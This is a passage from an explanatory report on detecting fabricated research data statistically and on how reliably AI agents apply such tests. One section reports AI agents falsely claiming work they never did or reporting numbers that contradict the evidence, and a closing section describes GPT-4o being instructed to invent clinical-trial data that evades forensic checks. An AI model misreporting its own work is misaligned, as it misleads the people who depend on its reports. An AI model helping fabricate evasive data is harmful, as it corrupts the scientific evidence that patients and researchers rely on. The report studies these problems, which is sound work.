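Only 12 of the 61 flags, about one in five, are correct. Genuine papers outnumber fabricated ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of false flags produces about four times as many false flags as correct ones.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. Before the test, the odds that a given paper is fabricated are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The test flags fabricated papers 12 times as often as genuine ones (60% ÷ 5%), a figure known as the likelihood ratio. The rule is:

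odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

This gives odds of 12 to 49, or a probability of 12 out of 61. The test supplies only the likelihood ratio. The odds before the test come from the base rate (the share of tested papers that are fabricated), which nobody knows well.

Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, cites two very different estimates. Fanelli's analysis of surveys found that about 2% of scientists admitted to misconduct such as fabricating or falsifying data. That is a share of researchers, many of whom write dozens of papers, and some offenders presumably do not confess. Stricker and Günther found that journals had retracted only 0.82 of every 10,000 psychology articles for misconduct, which leaves out every case that nobody caught. The test in the example gives very different results at different base rates:

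| Share of papers that are fabricated | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.82 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 80% |

The last row might apply to papers that editors already distrust. A flag on one of those papers deserves much more weight than the same flag on a paper picked at random from a journal.

### From a flag to an accusation

A checker who concludes from a flag that someone fabricated the data relies on five claims:

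1. The checker tested the right figures.
2. The data meet the assumptions of the test.
3. Genuine data would rarely produce such a result.
4. Fabricated data would produce it more often.
5. Fabrication is a likelier cause than an honest mistake.

The checker can introduce wrong figures, as when Barnett's program read a mean and its standard deviation as three separate numbers. A test's assumptions can also fail without warning, for example when someone applies GRIM to scores that are not whole numbers. Either error makes the p-value wrong, even when it seems conclusive.

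Crone tested the common assumption that fabricated data fail such tests more often by comparing 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar papers from the same journals and years. GRIM flagged 2.0% of the testable means in the retracted papers as impossible, against 1.5% in the others, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Statcheck found minor errors in 5.9% of the p-values in the retracted papers and 9.3% in the others. If that pattern holds generally, such an error is slight evidence against fabrication, perhaps because many fabricators let software calculate their results.

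Crone's figures have weaknesses. Papers seldom gave the size of each group, so he estimated it by dividing the total number of participants by the number of groups. If the estimate is wrong, a correct mean can look impossible. Much of the sample came from social psychology, where Diederik Stapel published his fabricated data, so the results may partly reflect his habits.

Even when chance can't explain a result, fabrication may not be more likely than an honest mistake. Suppose that 1% of genuine papers mislabel a standard error as a standard deviation, which can make a baseline p-value extremely small. A stricter threshold removes the flags that chance produces, but in a set of 1,000 papers, 20 of them fabricated, about ten with this mistake would remain. Even if the test caught all 20 fabricated papers, about a third of the flags would be labelling mistakes.

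### What a second test adds

If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, running it on the 61 flagged papers will flag about seven of the 12 fabricated papers and two or three of the 49 genuine ones. About three in four of the papers that both tests flag are therefore fabricated. However, requiring both flags misses about 13 of the original 20 fabricated papers.

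Two tests are independent if a genuine paper that fails one is no more likely than other genuine papers to fail the other. Tests on a single paper are seldom independent. If researchers leave out two participants but report the original sample size, that one error can produce an impossible mean, an impossible standard deviation and a failed SPRITE search. Reporting standard errors as standard deviations can distort both the baseline table and the apparent effect of the treatment.

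Suppose half of the 49 wrongly flagged papers fail the second test for the same reason they failed the first. Then about 24 genuine papers and seven fabricated ones fail both tests, and the share of flags that are correct rises only from 20% to 23%.

*Use as Directed?* (Eckmann, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in a milder setting. It used 1,500 articles to test programs that check how well papers report their methods. To check for the rules on who could take part in a study, two programs read the text and a third recognised flow charts. Together they scored at least 0.95 on a scale that penalises both missed items and false alarms, while the best single program scored 0.91. For blinding (whether participants or staff knew who received which treatment), all three programs read text, and the combination scored 0.89, no better than the best one alone.

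A checker therefore gains more from a different kind of evidence, such as laboratory records or a separate study by the same author, than from another calculation on the same table.

### Trying many tests

A checker who runs 20 independent tests on a genuine paper, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has a 64% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the checker then publishes only a test that flagged the paper, readers will see a one-in-twenty result and have no way of knowing about the other 19 tests.

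The number of tests is often larger than it seems, because choosing an outcome to examine, a sample size to assume or a rounding rule to apply creates more chances for a flag. Reading many papers does too.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a p-value must be below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. This makes false accusations rarer but misses more fabrication. A typical test based on the bell curve that catches 60% of fabricated papers at the 0.05 threshold would catch only about 20% at 0.0025.

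When a suspect has published several studies, Chris Hartgerink and colleagues recommend trying various tests on one study, then applying only the tests that found something to the others. Chance is unlikely to produce the same anomaly again in separate data. A repeated honest mistake, such as always mislabelling standard errors, could also cause the same anomaly in several studies, so the checker has to rule that out separately.

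### Researchers who fabricated data on request

The 60% and 5% in the example are made up. Measuring the real rates requires both data known to be fabricated and data that are almost certainly genuine. Hartgerink and colleagues collected both for *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*. Their genuine data came from the Many Labs projects, in which dozens of laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments and published everything. Each laboratory had little to gain from cheating.

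The first experiment concerned anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. The genuine data came from 36 laboratories that had asked people to guess four quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest, after showing them a low or a high number. The team then emailed 1,000 psychologists, and 39 of them invented results for the same four studies. Each made up 32 means and standard deviations that had to show an anchoring effect and no difference between men and women. A spreadsheet showed them immediately whether their numbers met these requirements. Each psychologist could receive a $30 gift card, and the three whose data were hardest to detect won another $50.

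In the second experiment, 28 researchers, nearly all from Dutch psychology departments, invented data for the Stroop task, in which people take longer to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" when it is printed in green. Each researcher made up an average response time and standard deviation for each of 25 participants in two conditions. They received €100, with another €100 for the best three, and described their methods in interviews. The comparison group was 21 genuine data sets.

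The table shows how often each test rated a randomly chosen fabricated dataset as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give 50%, and a lower figure means the test tended to rate the genuine data as more suspicious.

| Test | Anchoring (summary statistics) | Stroop (individual participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually large effects | 73–76% | 98% |
| Standard deviations too alike | 26–83%, depending on the version | 100% |
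| Unusual correlations between variables | – | 55–83% |
| Too many high p-values | 50–52% | – |
| Last digits | – | 38–51% |
| Benford's law | – | 2–55% |
| Several tests combined | 58–68% | 96% |

Large effects were the simplest warning sign and one of the best. Only three of the 28 invented Stroop effects fell within the range of the genuine ones, apparently because people exaggerate the effects they invent. Combining tests helped less than one might expect. In the anchoring experiment, the combinations did worse than the best single test because they included some tests that were no better than guessing.

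The Benford's law test flagged the averages in all 49 data sets, 28 fabricated and 21 genuine, because response times cover too narrow a range for the law to apply. The invented averages followed the law more closely than the genuine ones. The last-digit test flagged at most two of the fabricated sets and two of the genuine ones, so the researchers who fabricated data could invent convincing last digits.

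Hartgerink and colleagues originally planned a test of standard deviations that assumed guesses about miles and guesses about babies should vary by the same amount. It flagged none of the 75 sets under one measure and all of them under another. They then tried more than two dozen other versions, which they label exploratory. The best reached 83% and flagged nine of the 39 fabricated sets and none of the 36 genuine ones. Because it was the best of so many attempts, this result probably makes the test look better than it is.

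Even zero false positives in 36 genuine cases is consistent with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 8%. If the rate were that high and 2% of papers were fabricated, only about one in 18 flagged papers would actually be fabricated.

In the Stroop experiment, the test of standard deviations perfectly separated genuine from fabricated data sets, but every set, including the genuine ones, had a p-value of 0.006 or less. At the usual 5% threshold, a checker with only one genuine set would have called it fabricated. The test worked only when its results could be compared with those from genuine data on the same task, which few checkers have. The scores for correlations are probably also too high, because the team estimated the normal correlations from the same 21 genuine sets it then tested.

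Eleven of the 39 researchers in the anchoring experiment used a random number generator. Their fabrication could be detected from effect sizes only 60% of the time on average, compared with 80% for the others. In the Stroop experiment, random numbers made no consistent difference. The groups were too small to show whether using a random number generator makes fabrication harder to detect.

Volunteers who invent data for a gift card may work differently from someone with a career at stake, so the retracted papers Crone studied are a useful comparison. He measured effect size as the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation. The median effect size was 0.95 in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the others. The test for too many high p-values flagged none of the retracted papers and 3% of the others, so it did badly in this study too.

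Of the 36 retracted papers with enough data, 19 had significantly larger effects than similar papers. Crone did not test the similar papers against each other in the same way, so the false-positive rate is unknown. Honest papers can also report exaggerated effects, since journals prefer striking results and small studies produce them by chance.

Hartgerink and colleagues calculate that if 2% of papers were fabricated, and a test caught all of them but also flagged 5% of genuine papers, only 29% of the flagged papers would be fabricated. They advise against applying the tests widely or automatically. They would use the better ones for screening, then have someone who does not know the result inspect the data, so that the flag does not bias the inspection.

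### INSPECT-SR

People who write systematic reviews have to decide which trials to include without knowing any of these error rates. Wilkinson and colleagues developed INSPECT-SR to give them a common procedure. They started with 116 possible checks, taken from the literature and a survey of experts. They set aside 40 that required raw data and four that were impractical, which left 72 to try out.

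In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025), assessors applied the 72 checks to 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. The assessors understood research methods but did not need forensic training, since the final users would not have it either. They had some concerns about the authenticity of 24 trials (25%) and serious concerns about another six (6%). Assessment took more than three hours for 42% of the trials.

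Many checks failed for reasons unrelated to fabrication. The most common failure or possible failure, in 81% of trials, was that the data were not public, and 56% of trials had apparently not been registered in advance. For 28%, assessors doubted that the groups' variances differed by a plausible amount, but the recommended test rejects too many genuine trials when measurements are skewed. For 21%, they doubted the printed test results, although recalculating a p-value from rounded averages often gives a slightly different answer. A sound trial with a 5% chance of failing each of the 72 checks would fail three or four on average.

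Only two of the doubtful trials already had a retraction or an expression of concern. The assessors may have found problems that journals had missed, or they may have been too suspicious. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities, because nobody knows which of the 95 trials are genuine.

Excluding every doubtful trial would have left 11 of the 50 analyses with no trials. The effect on medicine as a whole would probably be smaller, because the team chose analyses with few trials, and 27 of the 50 had only one.

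The team shortened the list to 69 checks and ran a Delphi survey, in which experts score each item, see how everyone else scored it and then score it again. The 134 people who completed the second round rated each check from 1 to 9 for usefulness. Checks that at least 80% of them rated 7 or higher were kept, which left 29. These were cut to 21 in meetings in the summer of 2024. After the user test, 37 of the 40 testers thought their judgments had been reasonable, but this measures their confidence, not their accuracy.

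Besides the 11 checks on results, the finished tool has three on retractions and similar notices, five on how the researchers ran the trial (such as ethical approval and recruitment), and two on copied text and figures. Reviewers rate each group of checks as raising no, some or serious concerns, then rate the whole trial. They don't base these ratings on the number of failed checks, because a retraction can be enough on its own to raise serious concerns, while a missing registration may mean little.

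Reviewers use INSPECT-SR to judge whether a trial is trustworthy, because that is usually all they can establish. In the pilot, assessors had concerns about 30 of 95 trials. If about 2% of trials are fabricated, about two of the 95 would be. Even if both were among the 30, a reviewer who called all 30 fraudulent would be wrong about 28 of them. If 10% were fabricated, most of the accusations would still be false.

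Wrongly excluding a trial also does less harm than wrongly accusing someone of fabrication. Leaving out a sound trial makes the review's estimate less precise, and the reviewers can put the trial back if its authors explain the problem, whereas a false accusation can ruin a career. Cochrane's announcement, *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence*, accordingly says that the tool works "without requiring proof of deliberate wrongdoing".

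Wilkinson and colleagues also warn against using retractions to measure the tool's accuracy. Editors often leave bad papers in place, so concern about an unretracted paper may be correct. The warning is sound, but without that comparison nobody can yet say how often the tool is wrong.

In reviews that use such checklists, trials can raise concerns without clear evidence that their data were invented. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a review of a fertility treatment, applied another checklist, TRACT, to 14 trials for which it had no raw data. All 14 failed, mostly over registration, sample size or the choice of main outcome. *Fortified Human Milk Compared with Unfortified Human Milk*, a review of feeding for premature babies, used INSPECT-SR and raised concerns about ten trials that gave no protocol or registration number and few details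 of how they had assigned the babies to groups. In most of them, the reviewers found consistent numbers, plausible effects and no clear signs of manipulation.

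## How reliably AI agents apply the tests

To apply even a simple test like GRIM, an AI agent has to notice that a mean is worth checking, extract the right numbers, judge whether the test applies, do the arithmetic and interpret the result. Agents are most reliable at the arithmetic, because they can run code. The other four steps depend on reading and judgement, where mistakes are harder to see.

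Suppose 24 patients answer three questions about how much they trust their doctor, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers average the three answers into one score per patient and report a mean of 4.57. The 72 answers add up to 329, and 329 ÷ 72 rounds to 4.57, so the mean is correct. But the table gives only the mean and the number of patients, and only the methods section mentions the three questions.

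An agent that works from the table alone may assume one whole-number answer per patient. The total would then have to lie between 109.56 and 109.80, a range that contains no whole number, so the agent would call the mean impossible. With the correct denominator of 72, the total must lie between 328.68 and 329.40, and 329 fits.

The wrong denominator would produce many false positives. Genuine means of this score are multiples of 1/72, but the agent accepts only multiples of 1/24, so it rejects about two-thirds of them. If a paper reported six such means, the agent would flag at least one as impossible 99.9% of the time.

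Nobody seems to have measured how often agents make this mistake. A short search for studies that tested current agents on GRIM, statcheck, INSPECT-SR or raw-data forensics found only one task, in a broader benchmark. Mo and colleagues note that no widely adopted system yet combines automated statistical checks with image screening and comparison against trial registrations. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related work, in which models extract data or look for errors in papers.

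### Noticing that something needs checking

The one task is in *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 82 tasks that human researchers find straightforward and agents often fail. The agent acts as a peer reviewer and scores a manuscript on several criteria, including reproducibility. The experimental data supplied with the manuscript are fabricated, and every result ends in the same decimal digit. The agent is instructed to give a low score on any criterion with a serious problem.

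A last-digit test would expose the data immediately, since even 30 random digits would all be the same only about once in 10²⁹ attempts. Wang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. Only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, caught the fabrication. The same model missed it in two other harnesses, Hermes Agent and Mini-SWE-Agent, although its combination with Mini-SWE-Agent had the best overall score on the benchmark. Most agents reported smaller flaws instead.

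Each combination had only one attempt, so this result does not show that Claude Code is the better harness for such work. If Opus 4.7 had a one-in-three chance of success in each of the three harnesses, it would succeed in exactly one of them 44% of the time. The scoring program also looked for particular text patterns, so it could have missed an unusually worded answer. Still, 15 failures on an anomaly that one line of code would reveal suggest that agents do not routinely test digits.

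Detailed instructions help AI reviewers a great deal. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The numerical errors ranged from a small mismatch between the abstract and the main text to percentages that added up to more than 100. Each system reviewed the papers twice, first with a one-sentence request for a referee report and then with detailed instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of planted numerical errors that each system found.

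| System | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single call | 80.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single call | 55.8% | 79.1% | 55.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single call | 13.3% | 57.8% | 4.4% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 42.2% | 91.1% | 42.2% | 86.7% |

Each percentage is based on about 45 errors, so differences of a few points mean little, but Claude Code's jump is much larger than that. It had the same model and tools both times. On the astrophysics papers, it only read the PDF and replied when given the short request, but it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts when given the detailed instructions. An editor who just asks an agent to review a paper may therefore get no calculations, and the agent's review may not make that clear.

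These figures probably overstate how well the systems perform, because language models wrote the planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which used a similar method, warns that such errors may be easy for language models to spot. The planted errors also contradict something else in the paper, whereas skilfully invented data may not.

### Finding errors in published papers

Mistakes that authors really made are a fairer test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models tested. It found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched an acknowledged error. Most of the other models found almost nothing, and repeated runs rarely turned up the same errors. Only 22 of the 91 errors were inconsistent data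 or faulty statistics, the types closest to forensic work. Most of the rest were duplicated figures or mistakes in equations.

The 6.1% does not mean that 94% of o3's reports were false. *How Is Automated Research Evaluized?* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, points out that SPOT counts every finding outside its list of errors as a false positive, and that at least one of those findings was a true error. Son and colleagues considered it highly unlikely that a true error would be missing from the list. But the list averages barely more than one error per paper, and later work suggests that many papers contain several.

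Newer models do much better, though the improvement is hard to measure. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested AI systems on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in the equations and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single call. The Paper Assistant Tool, which splits a paper into parts and uses more computing time on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%).

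Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the old 21.1%, but that percentage covers every type of error, including duplicated figures, which o3 never found. In equations and proofs, o3 had caught 62.6% of errors in at least one of four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that the new grader was also more lenient about wording. The comparison does not include false alarms.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms in *To Err Is Human*. They used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published machine learning papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. A second call to GPT-5 reviewed each finding and removed those it classified as wrong. After this review, the checker still reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed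 263 (83.2%). The checker also found 60% of the 90 errors they planted in copies of their own papers.

Models and people also find different errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared them on papers about microbes and cancer. A human evaluator had found four errors in how the papers presented their results. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of the four, and both found the same one, a miscalculated percentage. But GPT-5 found three errors that the human had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found two.

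Two projects began checking papers in bulk after a well-publicised arithmetic error. A 2024 paper on flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils gave 60 times 7,000 as 42,000 instead of 420,000, which made people's exposure look close to the safety limit. Volunteers in the Black Spatula Project, named after the error, use language models to look for similar mistakes and contact authors privately if a problem seems real. YesNoError, a company funded through a cryptocurrency, checked more than 37,000 papers within about two months and posted its findings online, many before a person had verified them. Nicholas Brown, co-inventor of GRIM, told *Nature* in 2025 that 14 of 40 papers flagged on the site were false positives.

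### Extracting the right numbers

To apply GRIM, the agent needs the mean, the number of people and the number of questions behind each score. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), a preprint by Christian Cao and colleagues, reports that their system, otto-SR, extracted data from studies with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for human reviewers. If these rates applied independently to each of the three numbers, the system would get all three right 81% of the time and human reviewers 51% of the time.

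Even the better rate, 93.1%, could produce many false accusations. Suppose an agent misreads 6.9% of means and each misread mean is effectively random. When 24 people each give one whole-number answer, GRIM rejects 76% of random means, so about 5% of all means would fail because the agent misread them. Crone found that GRIM flagged 1.5% of the testable means in ordinary psychology papers, so the agent's mistakes could outnumber real inconsistencies by three to one. The error rate for means may be lower than 6.9%, because the 93.1% covers many kinds of study data and a mean in a tidy table may be easier to read than most.

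A misreading can also hide a problem. If the agent swaps two digits and reads the patients' mean as 4.75, the mean passes the test, because a total of 114 divided by 24 patients is 4.75. The agent has then used the wrong denominator and passed a number that the paper never printed.

Some errors arise when a paper's PDF is converted to text, before the model sees it. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) had a small language model extract the settings of computer simulations from research papers. Converting the PDFs to text destroyed 6.7% of the settings visible in them. While Son and colleagues were preparing SPOT, models mistook formulas garbled by the conversion for the authors' errors. They had GPT-4.1 correct the text against images of the pages, then checked the result by hand. In a table, conversion could turn a sample size of 24 with a raised footnote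 mark 3 into 243, and GRIM can't reject any two-decimal mean from a sample that large.

Confirming that a number appears in the paper does not show that the agent used the right number. A paper on a trial with two groups of 24 will also give the total, 48, and an agent can easily mistake that for the size of one group. The check would accept either number because both are in the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues used this kind of check when they looked for false positives. One model turned each numerical criticism into a calculation, and another confirmed that the paper contained the numbers.

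Comparing the extracted values with one another catches more errors. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested this on an artificial scientific dataset with errors in 15% of its records. It combined checks against physical limits, checks for agreement between separate reports of the same quantity, and a language model's review. The combination found 81% of the errors, and 85% of the records it flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged records would cut the share of wrong records from 15% to about 3%. The method caught every error of unit or scale but only 78% of the values that one report had copied from another, since copies agree with each other. A single trial has less to compare, but a checker can still test whether the group sizes add up and whether the printed test statistic matches the means.

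### Judging whether the test applies

In the example, the agent has to find the sentence about the three questions and realise that it changes the denominator. Experts can miss this too, as Sakaluk did in the dispute about smell and sexual arousal.

Papers often don't state whether a measurement was recorded in whole numbers. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* lists gestational age, disease duration and pain marked on a line among the measurements that may not be whole numbers. A paper may also name a questionnaire without explaining its scoring, so the agent has to look up the questionnaire's original publication.

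Agents may skip that lookup even when they can do it. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in what papers said about their sources, such as a reversed conclusion. In the astrophysics runs, Claude Code could fetch the cited papers, but the records show that it never did, and it found 26.7% of these errors even with detailed instructions. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, uses a program to retrieve and read each cited paper, and it found 46.7%. The two systems did about equally well on the machine learning papers, which Zubeldia and colleagues suggest is because the models already knew that literature. A model may likewise know a common depression scale but not a local hospital's questionnaire, so the safest design makes the lookup compulsory.

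Agents also misjudge assumptions that specialists take for granted. The mathematicians and materials scientists who examined the output for SPOT found that models overlooked a field's conventions and misunderstood calculations that a paper had not fully spelled out. The judging system in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues rejected 30% of the mathematical criticisms of the original astrophysics papers and 67% of those of the machine learning papers, compared with 3% of general criticisms. An equation that looks wrong may be right under a definition given ten pages earlier, just as 4.57 is possible once a reader knows about the three questions.

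No benchmark directly measures this step for forensic tests, and it may well be the weakest of the five. A checker can reduce the risk by requiring the agent to quote the sentence that shows how the researchers scored a variable. If the agent can't find such a sentence, it should report that GRIM may not apply.

### Running the calculation

A language model that answers without tools predicts its answer piece by piece, so it can make mistakes in long multiplication. If it writes a short program instead, the computer does the arithmetic. The same program can check ten thousand means as easily as one, and someone else can rerun it.

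In the experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues, Opus 4.7 with detailed instructions found 79.1% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers in a single call and 91.1% when run as Claude Code, which could run programs. Detection of mathematical errors rose by 16.4 percentage points. On the machine learning papers, which contain fewer statements that a program can check, running code made no clear difference.

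Programs that follow fixed rules can also raise few false alarms. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that checks manuscripts for faults such as citations that lead nowhere. In a test with 68 planted faults, the tool found 67 and raised no false alarms. An early version also looked up each reference in a database, often by title. A language model judged the tool's top findings on real papers and rated 14% true, 60% false and 26% uncertain. Most of the false findings came from the database lookups.

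Code can still be wrong. If 40 answers add up to 107, their mean is exactly 2.675, and many programs print it as 2.68. Python stores 2.675 as a slightly smaller number, so its rounding function returns 2.67. An agent that uses this function to list every possible mean will include 2.67 but not 2.68, and will wrongly call a reported mean of 2.68 impossible. Exact decimal arithmetic avoids the problem. An established package such as scrutiny is usually safer than a new script the agent writes for each paper, although scrutiny has had a bug too.

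### Interpreting the result

With the correct denominator, the patients' mean passes GRIM, but this is only weak evidence that the data are genuine. A mean invented for 72 answers would pass 72% of the time. If the mean had failed, the agent would still have had to rule out innocent explanations.

Some models report errors far too often. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three openly available models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether each article contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals. Even in *Humanities*, the journal with the fewest reported errors, DeepSeek R1 70B answered yes for 475 of the 826 articles on which it gave a usable answer.

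The models' yes answers may have been literally correct, since GPT-5 also found at least one mistake in nearly every paper that Bianchi and colleagues checked. But answering yes for nearly every paper doesn't help anyone choose which ones to investigate. If a model answers yes for 90% of genuine papers, then even if it also does so for every fabricated one, the likelihood ratio of a yes is only about 1.1, which is almost no evidence of fabrication.

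Better models can partly judge which mistakes matter. GPT-5 marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were on both lists. An agent that ranks its findings by importance will therefore put some trivial mistakes near the top and some serious ones near the bottom.

Authors who received comments from Google's tool before submitting to two computer science conferences also found many of them helpful and many wrong. More than 90% of those who answered a survey rated the comments as very or mostly helpful. The share who said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual was 55.8% at the theory conference and 64.8% at the machine learning conference. A common complaint was that the tool rejected correct proofs. Authors can discard a wrong comment about their own proof in a few minutes, but the same comment posted publicly about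 their work could damage their reputation.

Even a modest error rate produces many false claims when an agent checks thousands of papers. GPT-5 reported about 11,650 mistakes in the 2,500 papers. If 17% of those reports were wrong, as in the sample that people checked, nearly 2,000 were false. The researchers drew that sample only from papers with at least one supposedly substantive mistake, so the true number could be higher or lower.

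### Checking an agent's findings

A person should verify each finding before anyone outside the team hears about it. The quickest way is to ask the agent for the page and exact wording behind every number it used, the sentence that justifies the test, and the program it ran. In the example, a reader who looked for the sentence about scoring would find the three questions within a minute.

The person should also rerun the program, because an agent may falsely report its own work, for example by saying that all means pass GRIM when it tested only three. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, cites one project that traced most of its 114 integrity failures to work the agents claimed but never did, or to numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

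A second model can help, but its agreement is weaker evidence than a second person's. In the study of papers on microbes and cancer, models tended to point out the same limitations as one another, whereas the human experts raised different ones. After GPT-5 rechecked its own findings, 17% of them were still wrong. Running a model several times on a paper can find more errors, but it also adds false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues illustrate this with a model that lists ten problems per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. After ten runs, someone has to read about a hundred problems to find it.

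The checker also needs to know the agent's error rates. Zubeldia and colleagues reviewed a clean copy of every paper alongside copies with planted errors to measure both missed errors and false alarms. On the clean copies, most systems' criticisms were clearly false less than 10% of the time. However, language models did much of the judging, and a human checked the error-matching on only one paper.

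An editor who wants to use GRIM can run a similar test with papers whose authors have shared their raw data. The test set should include averaged scores, missing answers and means with a dropped final zero, because the simple calculation fails in those cases. To be 95% confident that an agent wrongly flags fewer than 1% of genuine papers, the editor needs it to check about 300 of them with no false flags.

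## Whether fabricators with AI can evade the tests

An AI agent that can run GRIM for an editor can also run it for someone who is inventing data. The argument that fabricators will therefore win has four premises:

1. The tests are public.
2. Each test checks a condition that software can compute.
3. Software can produce data that meet all these conditions at once.
4. The checker has nothing except the data to go on.

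If all four are true, invented data can pass every examination. Carrigan (2023) made a large part of this argument in the blog post *The ability of ChatGPT to generate a fake dataset*, writing that anyone who knows which patterns forensic analysts look for can tell ChatGPT to avoid them. Carrigan expected an arms race because journals could not sustain checking every data set by hand and would have to automate the work.

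The argument that fabricators can use AI to evade the tests is strong when the checker has only a printed paper. It is weaker when the checker has a large file of raw data, and weaker still when someone else holds records of the same events.

### Public tests and computable conditions

Most of the tests are public. Packages such as scrutiny and unsum are free, and the articles that introduced GRIM and the Carlisle method give the formulas. If the tests were secret, an accused author could not check the calculation. Wisman and Shrira could show that Sakaluk had used the wrong denominator only because they knew how GRIM works.

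But fabricators must settle on their numbers before publication, so they can prepare only for tests that already exist, while checkers can keep inventing new ones. Mendel published his pea counts in 1866, 34 years before Karl Pearson introduced the chi-squared test that Fisher used on them. Simonsohn began looking at number bunching after the hand sanitizer data were online.

The second premise, that software can compute each condition, is true of the tests for printed numbers. A program that invents every patient and then calculates the averages correctly will pass GRIM and GRIMMER. Benford's law is no harder to satisfy. *Double-Crossing Benford's Law* (Kazemitabar, 2021) showed that someone can construct a list that follows the law and has a chosen size, average, minimum and maximum. Other researchers had suggested that a perfect fit is suspicious, since genuine lists deviate a little.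 A fabricator would then have to aim for a range of deviations, but software can compute that too.

Some checks rely on general knowledge rather than a formula, such as whether 40 carrots is a believable helping for a child or whether a small clinic could have recruited 600 patients in a month. Language models have much of this knowledge, so these checks offer less protection than they did when fabricators had only a random number generator.

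In *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, Gibney (2026) reported for *Nature* that some language models will help with academic fraud.

### An invented eye trial

In November 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent a clinical trial comparing two kinds of corneal transplant for keratoconus, a disease that distorts the front of the eye. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), the 160 men and 140 women in the invented data did better with one operation than with the other, as the researchers had asked. A real trial of 77 people had found in 2010 that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years.

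At *Nature*'s request, Jack Wilkinson, who led the work on INSPECT-SR, and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the file. Many patients' names did not match their recorded sex, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. The eye measurements before surgery were unrelated to those afterwards.

Wjst, who later worked with Taloni, used a short program to find more flaws and described them in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* A suspicious number of patients were 17 years old, planned operations fell on weekends, and the scores for corrected vision took only five different values.

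The experts disagreed on some points. Wjst did not expect vision before and after the operation to be strongly related, which is reasonable if the transplant replaces the damaged part of the eye. Wjst also thought a real file must have missing values, but researchers often drop incomplete records before analysing or sharing their data.

A fabricator who reads this list of flaws can try to correct them. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) tested how far that works in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*. In November 2024 they had GPT-4o invent 12 data sets for three fictional studies of eye treatments. The data sets failed 103 of 304 forensic checks (33.9%). The failures included 12 for names that did not match the patient's sex, 12 for first visits at weekends, 12 for variables with almost no correlation, nine for wrongly calculated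 ages and seven for repetitive last digits.

The team then built a customised version of the model, instructed it to avoid such signs, and had it invent another 12 data sets. These failed 14 of 304 checks (4.6%). Four of the 12 passed every check, but the other eight still had suspicious distributions or other problems.

"Eight out of twelve caught" overstates how well the checks worked. The files went through 304 checks, about 25 each. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of genuine files, and the checks were independent, genuine data would produce about 15 failures, and only about 27% of genuine files would pass every check. The improved fakes did no worse than genuine files would under these assumptions. The true false-positive rate was probably lower, because some checks, such as comparing names with sex, rarely fail on real data. But both groups of files were fabricated, so the study does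 not show how many genuine trials would have passed.

Passing the checks is also weak evidence that a file is genuine. Even if every genuine file passed all the checks, a pass would be only three times as likely from a genuine file as from one of the improved fakes.

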